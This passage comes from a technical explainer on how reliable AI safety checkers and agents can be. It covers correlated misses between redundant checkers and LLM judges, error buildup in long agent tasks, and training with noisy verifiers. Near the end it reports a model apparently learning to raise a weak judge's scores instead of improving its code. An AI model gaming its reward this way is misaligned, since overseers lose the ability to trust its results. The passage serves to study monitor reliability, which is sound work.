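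Bishop and colleagues also regard software faults as systematic. For them, the uncertainty is about which circumstances cause a failure and when those circumstances will arise. The leap-year example is a good reason not to trust a clean record, but it doesn't weaken the case against claims of extreme reliability. The rule of three describes the most favourable situation, in which nothing changes between test and use. Strigini (2025) makes this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list. The assumption of no change is normally wrong, but a claim that lacks support even under that assumption is overoptimistic.

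### The practical limit of about one in ten thousand

In *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009), Rushby considers it feasible to measure software failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴ by representative testing. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines used the same figure as a limit, so a plant's safety analysis could never assume that safety-critical software failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands.

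Sizewell B, a British reactor, went through licensing in the early 1990s. Bishop and colleagues report that its software-based protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough to support this claim. The plant also had a simpler, hardware-based protection system. A review found that, with this second system, the plant would meet its safety requirements even if the software failed on 1 demand in 1,000. Regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence.

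In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the smallest failure rate that can be established depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget for testing. They deny having set a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, which later writers often attributed to them. By then, faster computers had made very large simulated tests practical, so the main doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the method of judging each result could be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in 10 million for Sizewell B.

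Testing an AI checker has the same difficulty. Running 360,000 commands through a classifier is cheap, but somebody has to label them correctly.

### Doubt about the claim itself

A claim made with 95% or 99% confidence may still be wrong, and that possibility adds to the risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model accepts a risk of up to:

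0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³ per flight

That is 10,000 times the certified figure, and almost all of it comes from the models that do not deserve their certificates.

Bishop and colleagues derive the general limit. If an expert believes, with doubt x, that a system's probability of failure per demand is at most y, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as x + y − xy. This bound assumes the worst case, in which the system always fails if the expert is wrong. An expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 demands can therefore guarantee only that the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 1 in 100. To guarantee the example service's 8.3 in a million this way, an expert would have to be more than 99.999% certain.

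Strigini recommends adding a weaker backup claim that would hold even if the main one were wrong. If engineers could show that even the bad airliner models had at most one accident in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. A long period of safe, closely monitored operation without surprises lowers the bound further.

### Multiplying miss rates

If one checker isn't reliable enough, the company can add another and block any action to which either objects. If the two checkers fail independently and each misses 1% of dangerous actions, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. The company can confirm each 1% rate with a few hundred test cases. Adding a checker also causes more false alarms, since two checkers that each block 1% of harmless actions may block almost 2% between them.

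The calculation changes if the checkers share a weakness, such as a kind of command that was missing from the training data of both. Let β be the share of each checker's misses that come from a common cause, and p the miss rate of each. Then, approximately:

both miss = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both checkers miss | Breaches a year in the example service |
|---|---|---|
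| None | 0.010% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.020% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 0.108% | 13 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 60 |
| All | 1% | 120 |

If two checkers each have a 1% miss rate and 1% of their misses have a common cause, there are about twice as many breaches as with independent checkers. If 10% have a common cause, there are about eleven times as many. Common causes also reduce the benefit of better checkers. Lowering both miss rates from 1% to 0.1% cuts joint misses by a factor of a hundred when the checkers are independent, but only by a factor of about eleven when 10% of their misses have a common cause. A third checker with the same weakness would hardly help.

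Ruling out even a small share of failures common to both checkers takes many test cases. Suppose the first checker misses 100 of 10,000 dangerous test cases and the second catches all 100. By the rule of three, the second checker misses at most 3% of the first one's misses, so both miss at most 3% of 1%, or 0.03%, of dangerous cases. The company would get the same limit by treating the pair as one checker with no misses in 10,000 cases. The second checker probably makes the service safer, but the company needs as many test cases as before to prove it.

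Butler and Finelli show that a test with no joint failures does not establish that versions of a program fail independently. In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from it that the versions were independent would underestimate the failure rate of a three-version system by a factor of more than 300.

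### Separately written programs fail together

Some engineers have separate teams write the same program, hoping that the versions will fail independently. The versions run in parallel, and a vote decides the output. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in a well-known 1986 experiment, which Butler and Finelli summarise. They ran 27 versions of a program on 1,000,000 inputs, and the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions with that failure rate would fail together on about one in two million inputs. Joint failures were much more common than independence predicted, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

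Redundancy still helped. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis of the same data by Hatton, who found that a majority vote among three versions reduced failures by a factor of 5 to 9 on average. If the versions had failed independently, each at the average rate, the vote would have reduced failures by a factor of nearly 500.

Separate teams can make similar mistakes, and versions written to the same specification share any error in it. Littlewood and Strigini also give a reason that would apply even if the teams had nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others, so both versions tend to fail on the same ones, as the two stages often did in Li's security systems. If two checkers find the same cases hard to the same degree, the result is:

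both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across cases

Suppose that 10% of dangerous actions are hard to detect, and that each of two checkers misses 9.1% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the rest. Each checker misses 1% of dangerous actions overall, but 0.083% get past both, about eight times the 0.01% found by multiplying the two overall miss rates. Fewer would get past both if the checkers had high miss rates on different actions.

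Aviation regulators disagree about the value of separate versions. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European regulator, EASA, promotes dissimilar software for flight controls but says it does not require it. EASA does not accept a careful development process as the only protection against a shared fault that would disable all flight controls. The FAA disagrees, and in 2022 the two regulators were trying to harmonise their positions.

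### Nine AI judges with two effective votes

Language models from different companies also make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one chosen by most of 100 human annotators. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, a number that would have averaged less than one if their errors were independent.

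Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more similar judges can't raise it above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent judges would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

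Kohli found between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes on two other sets of inference questions and on a task of choosing the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models with publicly available weights overlapped somewhat less and were worth 3.51 independent judges. Using different models helped a little, since errors had an average correlation of 0.24 between different models and 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed.

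The number of effective votes on these tasks doesn't carry over directly to safety checks. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and the models' error rates were far higher than those of a usable gate. But if two gates that each miss 1% of dangerous actions had errors as strongly correlated as those of Kohli's judges, about 0.4% of dangerous actions would get past both, 40 times as many as if the errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.2, about 0.2% would get past both.

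### A component that may have no faults

Engineers may be able to argue that a very simple program has no faults. Rushby credits the idea to Littlewood and calls it "possible perfection". A perfect program never fails, however many demands it receives. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can estimate the probability that it is. The evidence might include formal verification, in which software tools check a proof that the program meets its specification.

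This helps most when a simple component backs up a complex one. Littlewood and Rushby showed that engineers may then multiply two probabilities after all:

chance that both fail ≤ failure rate of the complex component × chance that the simple one is imperfect

Two fallible components tend to fail on the same hard inputs. A perfect component never fails, and whether a component is perfect doesn't depend on the input it receives. The formula also covers the worst case, in which an imperfect backup fails every time it is needed.

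Suppose the example service sends payments through a classifier that misses 1% of forbidden payments (those above a customer's limit), and then through a spending cap. If the cap's code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault, the chance that a forbidden payment passes both is at most 1 in 100,000. This number is a degree of belief, not a prediction that one in every 100,000 forbidden payments will get through. Most likely the cap is perfect and none ever will, but if it is faulty, up to 1% of them could get through every month.

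The assessor must also account for anything that could make both components fail, such as a wrong limit in the customer's record. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such an error would raise the total risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Rushby considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical software. He treats them as a problem for the safety analysis of the whole system, one that formal verification does not solve. The expired domain on Salesforce's trusted list was an error of this kind.

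The probability of perfection is hard to justify because it rests largely on expert judgement. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The argument also doesn't work for a classifier with a known miss rate, since every miss shows that it is imperfect.

### A simple safety layer around a complex system

Lui Sha's Simplex architecture for control systems pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally runs the system, and the simple one takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state. Safety depends on the simple controller and the mechanism that switches to it, so engineers don't have to prove that the complex controller rarely errs.

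*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, a Simplex design for self-driving cars. A neural network plans the route and looks for obstacles, while a safety layer uses a conventional algorithm to check for obstacles with laser measurements. Engineers can calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the algorithm to be certain to detect it. From this they derive a speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses a dangerous obstacle, the safety layer brings the car to a full stop. Because it has no other response, it can make the car drive too cautiously.

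In the new design, when a plan violates a constraint, the safety layer sends that constraint to the network to get another plan. If the second plan also fails the check, the safety layer performs an action that it has verified as safe. Bansal and colleagues prove that this procedure always chooses a safe action, provided that the check never approves an unsafe one. The car must also start in a state from which a safe action exists, and each safe action must lead to another such state. The safety software must also operate within the conditions for which it is valid, including the limits of its sensors. The proof thus assumes that the check has a miss rate of zero. Engineers still have to justify that assumption, but for a much smaller and simpler component than the neural network.

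The new design also lets the safety layer use the network's lane detection, although safety standards normally forbid that layer from relying on such unverified information. Bansal and colleagues treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. An error in one therefore can't spread to the other, but both can use the same sensors, so bad weather could still impair both at once.

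In the example service, a Simplex design would let the agents propose any command, while a small program checked each one and blocked those the customer's permissions did not cover. Blocking a command is usually safe before a database migration begins, but doing so halfway through could leave the data unusable. The program would therefore also need a reliable way to restore the previous state.

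## Experiments on how errors accumulate in long AI tasks

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that an AI agent is as likely to make a mistake at its thousandth step as at its first. Researchers can test this by giving agents the same work at different lengths and comparing the results with the formula. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents in long tasks and leaves open whether any general theory can predict how reliable such agents will be. For now, the formula is most useful as a null model, a baseline to compare with agents' actual performance.

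### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total task so that a model could fail only at carrying out a plan. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the total and reports the result. The model doesn't have to decide what to do next or know anything about the world.

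In the first test, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Five of the seven got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have reached that point only at turn 69. To reach it by turn 15, a model must average about 95% per turn or less, so accuracy on the first turn was a poor predictor of accuracy on later turns. Part of the reason may be that the total starts at zero, so the first turn requires no addition.

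Models that reason in writing before they answer did far better. In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table shows the error rate per step that would produce this result if errors were independent and the model never corrected them.

| Model (2025) | Longest list | Implied error rate per step |
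|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers. GPT-5's implied error rate is close to one in ten thousand. If that rate held on longer lists, GPT-5 would have a 36% chance of adding 10,000 numbers correctly.

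### Errors that lead to more errors

In the turn-by-turn test, accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's exposure to its own earlier mistakes.

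To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote each model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a flawless history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Harder questions can't explain this effect, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history was flawless, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

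With written reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded them for getting the task right, which may have weakened their tendency to continue a text in the way it began. Another is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they reasoned afresh at each turn. Deleting older turns also helped models without written reasoning, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on those turns. Telling models to recheck their totals had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

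Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because it starts only after the first mistake. It matters when each mistake does its own harm. For example, an agent that has approved one bad invoice may be more likely to approve another. The expected number of wrong payments is then higher than np if p was measured with the agent always starting from a clean history. A company can avoid this by having its checker judge each action in a new conversation, without its earlier verdicts.

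The effect is harder to measure in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that similar behaviour occurred in about 20% of failures on research questions, 33% on online shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks. These estimates rely on the researchers' judgement of which steps were wrong, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it can't do the task.

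### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, AI models that had to produce the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

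Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, for every move. Each call contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next call. No call included the earlier conversation, so the input didn't get longer as the task went on. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased.

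The model still made about one mistake in 1,000 moves, which would mean about 1,000 mistakes in the full puzzle. To remove them, the researchers asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer only once it was k votes ahead of every other answer. If each vote is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, then:

chance that the wrong answer wins = e^k / (e^k + (1 − e)^k)

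With one error in 1,000 votes, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Wrong move accepted | Chance of solving all 20 disks without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically none |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

The researchers chose a lead of three, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This was a single run, but a million correct moves in a row would have been practically impossible at the model's own error rate.

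Voting needs only slightly more calls per step as the task gets longer. At this error rate, raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong move about 1,000 times rarer. A task 1,000 times longer would therefore need a lead of four instead of three, or about a third more calls per move. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total computation grows in proportion to s × ln(s). This works only if each call covers very little of the task. If each call had to produce many moves, separate attempts would rarely match in every detail, and the computation would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

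### Suspect answers and shared mistakes

The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and asked the model again. The researchers had noticed that the model's reasoning sometimes became confused and circular. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (pieces of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and shorter ones about 0.1%. But discarding the long answers hardly changed the average error rate, because they were so rare.

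Discarding long or badly formatted answers mattered more because some moves were unusually hard for the model. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong far more often when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting. Discarding those answers removed some of these double errors, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting before an answer was far enough ahead.

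An earlier test had not suggested that this would happen. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. By the rule of three, this result supports only a claim of fewer than about 3 double errors per 10,000 moves, so there could still be up to about 300 in the full puzzle.

Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes more often than not. If 40% of its answers to a question are right and the rest agree on the same wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right one only 23% of the time. Asking the same model again therefore reduces random errors but makes systematic ones more likely. In the example service, repeating the check could stop a checker from occasionally letting through a familiar kind of deletion, but not from missing commands in a language it can't read.

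Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where a majority vote among answers from Gemma3 12B lengthened runs only slightly. Each vote was based on the same conversation, including any earlier mistakes, whereas each call in the puzzle began with a short description of the current position. This may explain part of the gap, but the experiments also used different models, tasks and voting rules.

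### Why the puzzle is a favourable case

Meyerson and colleagues knew the correct answer to every move in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample, calculate how many votes ahead an answer had to be, and check the finished solution. The prompt already contained the strategy, each move had only one right answer under it, and two votes agreed only if they were identical. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the same puzzle without any mistakes. They chose it to test whether a language model could carry out a very long plan.

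Few of the jobs people give AI agents divide up so neatly. An agent that fixes a bug must decide which files to read and what counts as a fix, and two good solutions may have almost no code in common. Voting would then require a way to tell whether two answers are equivalent, and that judgement could be wrong too. A person or an agent also has to divide the job into steps, and if the division is wrong, executing each step perfectly won't help. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results with agents that split up multiplication problems themselves, but leave open which important tasks can't easily be split this way.

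The puzzle also doesn't change between moves, so voting could take as long as needed before each move was made. Many agent actions can be delayed in the same way. For example, a company can hold a payment while several checks run. But if an agent has to run a command to find out what it does, the command has already changed something before anyone can vote on the result.

### How agents fail in more realistic tasks

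Wang, Bai and colleagues built HORIZON, a set of tasks that get longer in controlled stages (*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, 2026). They measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent's wasted actions don't make the task count as longer. To lengthen a task, they inserted necessary steps, such as permission checks, or combined several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

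As tasks grew longer, planning mistakes and forgotten instructions made up most of the failures. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the formula, in which every kind of mistake has a constant chance per step. Longer tasks would then fail more often, but the mix of causes would stay about the same. In one example, a robot agent reliably moves a single coloured cube but fails completely when the job takes three steps. If it succeeded at each step 95% of the time and errors were independent, it would complete all three steps 86% of the time. The longer job probably requires something the short one doesn't, such as keeping the steps in the right order.

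A language model classified the HORIZON failures, so the exact mix of causes is uncertain. On 40 runs that people also labelled, the model's agreement with them was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human annotators agreed with each other less, at 0.61, which suggests the causes of these failures are open to interpretation.

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers and concluded that failures compound non-linearly as tasks get longer. That finding alone is consistent with the formula, which is also non-linear. In one study the review cites, web agents that completed 40–50% of short tasks completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history of other interactions. The information they needed was still in the conversation, but the agents lost track of the goal and repeated useless actions. The tasks were the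 same, so their difficulty doesn't explain the drop.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced where the mistakes began in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Half of the runs in the larger of their two collections went wrong within the first 18% of their length. In 72% of all the failed runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the mistake before the run ended, but the agents rarely acted on it. In 31%, an agent or a tool detected a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief, so they soon got stuck again.

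These figures can't show how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failures. Early first mistakes are also consistent with a constant error rate, because the first of several errors tends to come early. An AI model did the labelling, and nobody has yet checked a sample by hand. Where an earlier human label existed, the model's choice of the first mistake was within one step of it in 59% of cases.

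Some runs failed for reasons unrelated to accumulated mistakes. A text search of one set of 58 failed runs found that 26 had ended when a content filter blocked the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

### Why recovery can matter more than accuracy

Wang and colleagues describe a simple model in which a mistake doesn't immediately ruin a run. The run is always in one of three states:

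- clean, with no uncorrected mistake
- contaminated, with a mistake that the agent could still correct
- irreversibly failed

At each step, a clean run has probability q of becoming contaminated. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r or fails permanently with probability b; otherwise it stays contaminated. The researchers' example uses q = 3% and b = 5%. The table adds a second error rate and a longer run.

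| Error rate (q) | Recovery rate (r) | Not failed after 100 steps | Not failed after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 11% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0 | 46% | 6% |
| 3% | 25% | 64% | 25% |
| 1% | 25% | 85% | 62% |

Without recovery, cutting the error rate from 3% to 1% raises an agent's chance of lasting 100 steps from 11% to 46%. Keeping the error rate at 3% but giving the agent a 25% chance per step of recovering raises it to 64%. The advantage of recovery over the lower error rate is larger after 300 steps.

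A mistake leads to permanent failure with probability b / (b + r), where r is the recovery rate. With no recovery, this probability is 100%. With b at 5% and r at 25%, it is 5 / 30, or one in six, so adding recovery helps about as much as making mistakes six times rarer. Raising an already high recovery rate would help less.

The numbers in the table are invented, and real recovery rates vary a great deal. In the study mentioned earlier, agents recovered far more often in software engineering than in computer use, which suggests that the same error rate can do far more damage in one kind of work than in another. Recovery also has to fix the cause of the mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the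 agents would probably have made the same mistake again.

A breach of a hard limit leaves no contaminated state for an agent to correct, so self-correction doesn't make up for a gate that allowed the breach. Self-correction can still reduce the number of dangerous actions that reach the gate, if the agent notices its mistake before proposing the action.

### A constant failure rate and METR's time horizons

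METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, times skilled people on tasks and then gives the same tasks to agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Its 80% horizon is always shorter, and is the length it completes in four out of five attempts.

According to Albayaydh and colleagues' summary of METR's early 2025 results, AI agents succeeded on nearly 100% of tasks of under four minutes and less than 10% of tasks of over four hours. A constant failure rate could produce both figures. An agent with a 50% chance of failing in each hour of work would complete 95% of four-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

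Comparing the two horizons is a stricter test. If an agent has a constant chance of failure per minute, its chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task, and the ratio of the horizons is fixed:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. At a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon. The agent therefore failed more often on fairly short tasks, or less often on long ones, than it would have at a constant failure rate. Later models have longer horizons, and the ratio between their 80% and 50% horizons may differ.

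METR's tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, which could explain its figures even if the agent does not become more reliable as it works. For example, suppose that 30% of tasks at every length are hard, with a 50% chance that the agent fails within 20 minutes, and the other 70% are easy, with a 50% chance that it fails within 10 hours. The failure rate is constant within each task. Across all tasks, the 50% horizon is then 4 hours 51 minutes and the 80% horizon is 26 minutes, almost exactly METR's figures. This happens because hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, and almost all the successes at long lengths are on easy tasks.

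The ratio therefore rules out a single failure rate for all tasks, but not a constant rate within each task. It is also an estimate, because METR reads both horizons off a curve fitted to results from many tasks. To find out how the failure rate changes during a task, researchers need to run the same kind of work at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did. Mixing different tasks can also mislead research on predicting failures. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis in which a predictor's apparent success came mostly from comparing runs of different tasks. It did little better than chance at telling early on which runs of the same task would succeed.

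A company that plans with an average failure rate can overestimate or underestimate how often an AI will succeed. If it extrapolated from the 50% horizon with the formula, it would expect 80% success on jobs of an hour and a half, but METR's figures put the 80% horizon at less than half an hour. On very long jobs, the same extrapolation would be too pessimistic.

### Two readings of the formula

In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a pessimistic conclusion from the formula, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If a language model has any fixed chance of going wrong at each step and never corrects itself, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the experiments cast doubt on whether an agent has to keep the same error rate and leave its errors uncorrected.

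Sinha and colleagues conclude that small gains in accuracy per step make error-free runs much longer. Modest progress on short tests can therefore accompany the rapid growth in METR's time horizons, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Chen and colleagues regard that growth as a measured trend rather than a law. They also point out that better surrounding software can let the same model complete longer tasks, so the gain need not come from the model's own accuracy.

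How far to trust an agent depends partly on whether the length of its work is fixed. In a 500-step job, every improvement in accuracy makes the agent more likely to finish correctly, and at some point it becomes good enough. The example service runs indefinitely, and customers may give it more work as its agents improve. If the agents became ten times less likely to propose a dangerous action but took ten times as many actions, the checker would still have to stop 1,000 dangerous actions a month.

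## Experiments on training AI models with a faulty checker

A company can also use a checker to train its agents to propose fewer dangerous actions. The checker's verdicts then serve only as rewards, which makes it a signal component. Most open AI models that reason through maths and programming problems learned this way, from a program that compares answers with a key or runs code against tests. To measure the effect of errors, researchers take a task with a reliable checker, introduce errors into its verdicts during training, and test the trained model with the original checker.

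### How the training works

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the usual method as a loop:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The checker gives each answer a score, such as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. The result is the answer's "advantage".
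4. The software adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model generates eight answers to a question and two are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

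The checker can make a false approval, which rewards a wrong answer, or a false rejection, which withholds the reward from a correct one. A false approval corresponds to a miss by a gate, and a false rejection corresponds to a false alarm.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose that all the verdicts in a group are wrong with probability p. When that happens, each score r becomes 1 − r and the average m becomes 1 − m, while the standard deviation s stays the same. The new advantage is:

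((1 − r) − (1 − m)) / s = −(r − m) / s

This is exactly the opposite of the correct advantage, A. On average, the training software therefore works with:

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

If 20% of groups are flipped, the average update still points in the right direction but has only 60% of its proper size. It falls to zero at 50% and reverses above that. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) derive this result in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* but warn that real training follows it only roughly. The training software limits how far one update can move the model, so a correct update and a reversed one may not cancel exactly. In their experiments, the software also penalised answers without a properly marked block of code, and the flips did not change these penalties.

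If errors affect answers one at a time, J takes the place of 1 − 2p. On average, a correct answer scores 1 minus the false-rejection rate, and a wrong answer scores the false-approval rate. J is the difference. According to Rad and colleagues, the model improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. They argue that as long as J is positive, errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. At a J of 0.5, training would take roughly twice as many steps.

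The detector in the example service has a J of 0.89. By this rule, training with it would take about 12% longer if its errors were random. As a gate, the same detector lets through 100 dangerous actions a month.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

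| J | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted it would. The experiment can't show that the noisy runs would eventually have caught up, because all of them stopped after 1,410 steps.

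False approvals also did more damage than false rejections at the same J, possibly because the model's starting accuracy was low. When only 13% of answers are correct, a checker that approves 70% of wrong answers gives about five-sixths of its rewards to wrong answers. A checker that rejects 70% of correct answers gives fewer rewards, but only to correct answers.

### How much random error a model can tolerate

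Plesner and colleagues mainly trained two models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. Each model wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's score was the share of tests it passed. The researchers then tested the trained models on 90 other problems and scored their answers without added errors.

When the checker made no errors, Qwen3 8B averaged 89.0 out of 100 across two fixed points late in training. When the researchers flipped the results of whole groups, its score was less than 1 point lower at every error rate they tested from 5% to 20%. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%.

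These small losses are uncertain because each setting had only three to six runs. At an error rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. This interval covers only differences between training runs, and a different set of problems would add more uncertainty. Plesner and colleagues therefore do not claim a general tolerance threshold.

Performance fell sharply once 40% of the verdicts were flipped. At that rate, the best score during training was 8 points lower than with error-free verdicts, and at 50% it was 30 points lower. Even at 50%, where the flipped results carried no information on average, the model did better than before training. The penalties for incorrectly formatted code were still correct, so the model could at least learn the format.

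The drop in scores also depended on which results were wrong together. The next table shows the best scores during training. Every row except the first has an error rate of 10%.

| What the researchers flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All results for a whole group of answers | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test's results for every answer in a group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All results for a single answer | 86.4 | 86.6 |
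| A single test result | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Flipping results for single answers or single tests lowered performance by 3 to 5 points, compared with 1.4 points or less when the error affected the whole group. Most of these figures come from only one or two runs, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Suppose one of 16 answers is correct. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, the checker approves 1.5 wrong answers on average, so it rewards more wrong answers than correct ones. If the checker instead flips all 16 verdicts together 10% of the time, it rewards only the correct answer the other 90% of the time.

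All these errors were redrawn each time a problem came up, so the model could not learn to cause them. Plesner and colleagues also tried checkers with natural errors, by asking language models to predict whether a program would pass its tests. The best score was 87.1 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 70.4 with a judge of 4 billion. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 65.2 while the scores the judge gave went up. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passing results. The experiment had one run per judge and can't show what went wrong, but the pattern fits a model that had learned to get higher scores from the judge instead of writing better code.

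### Where random errors do lasting harm

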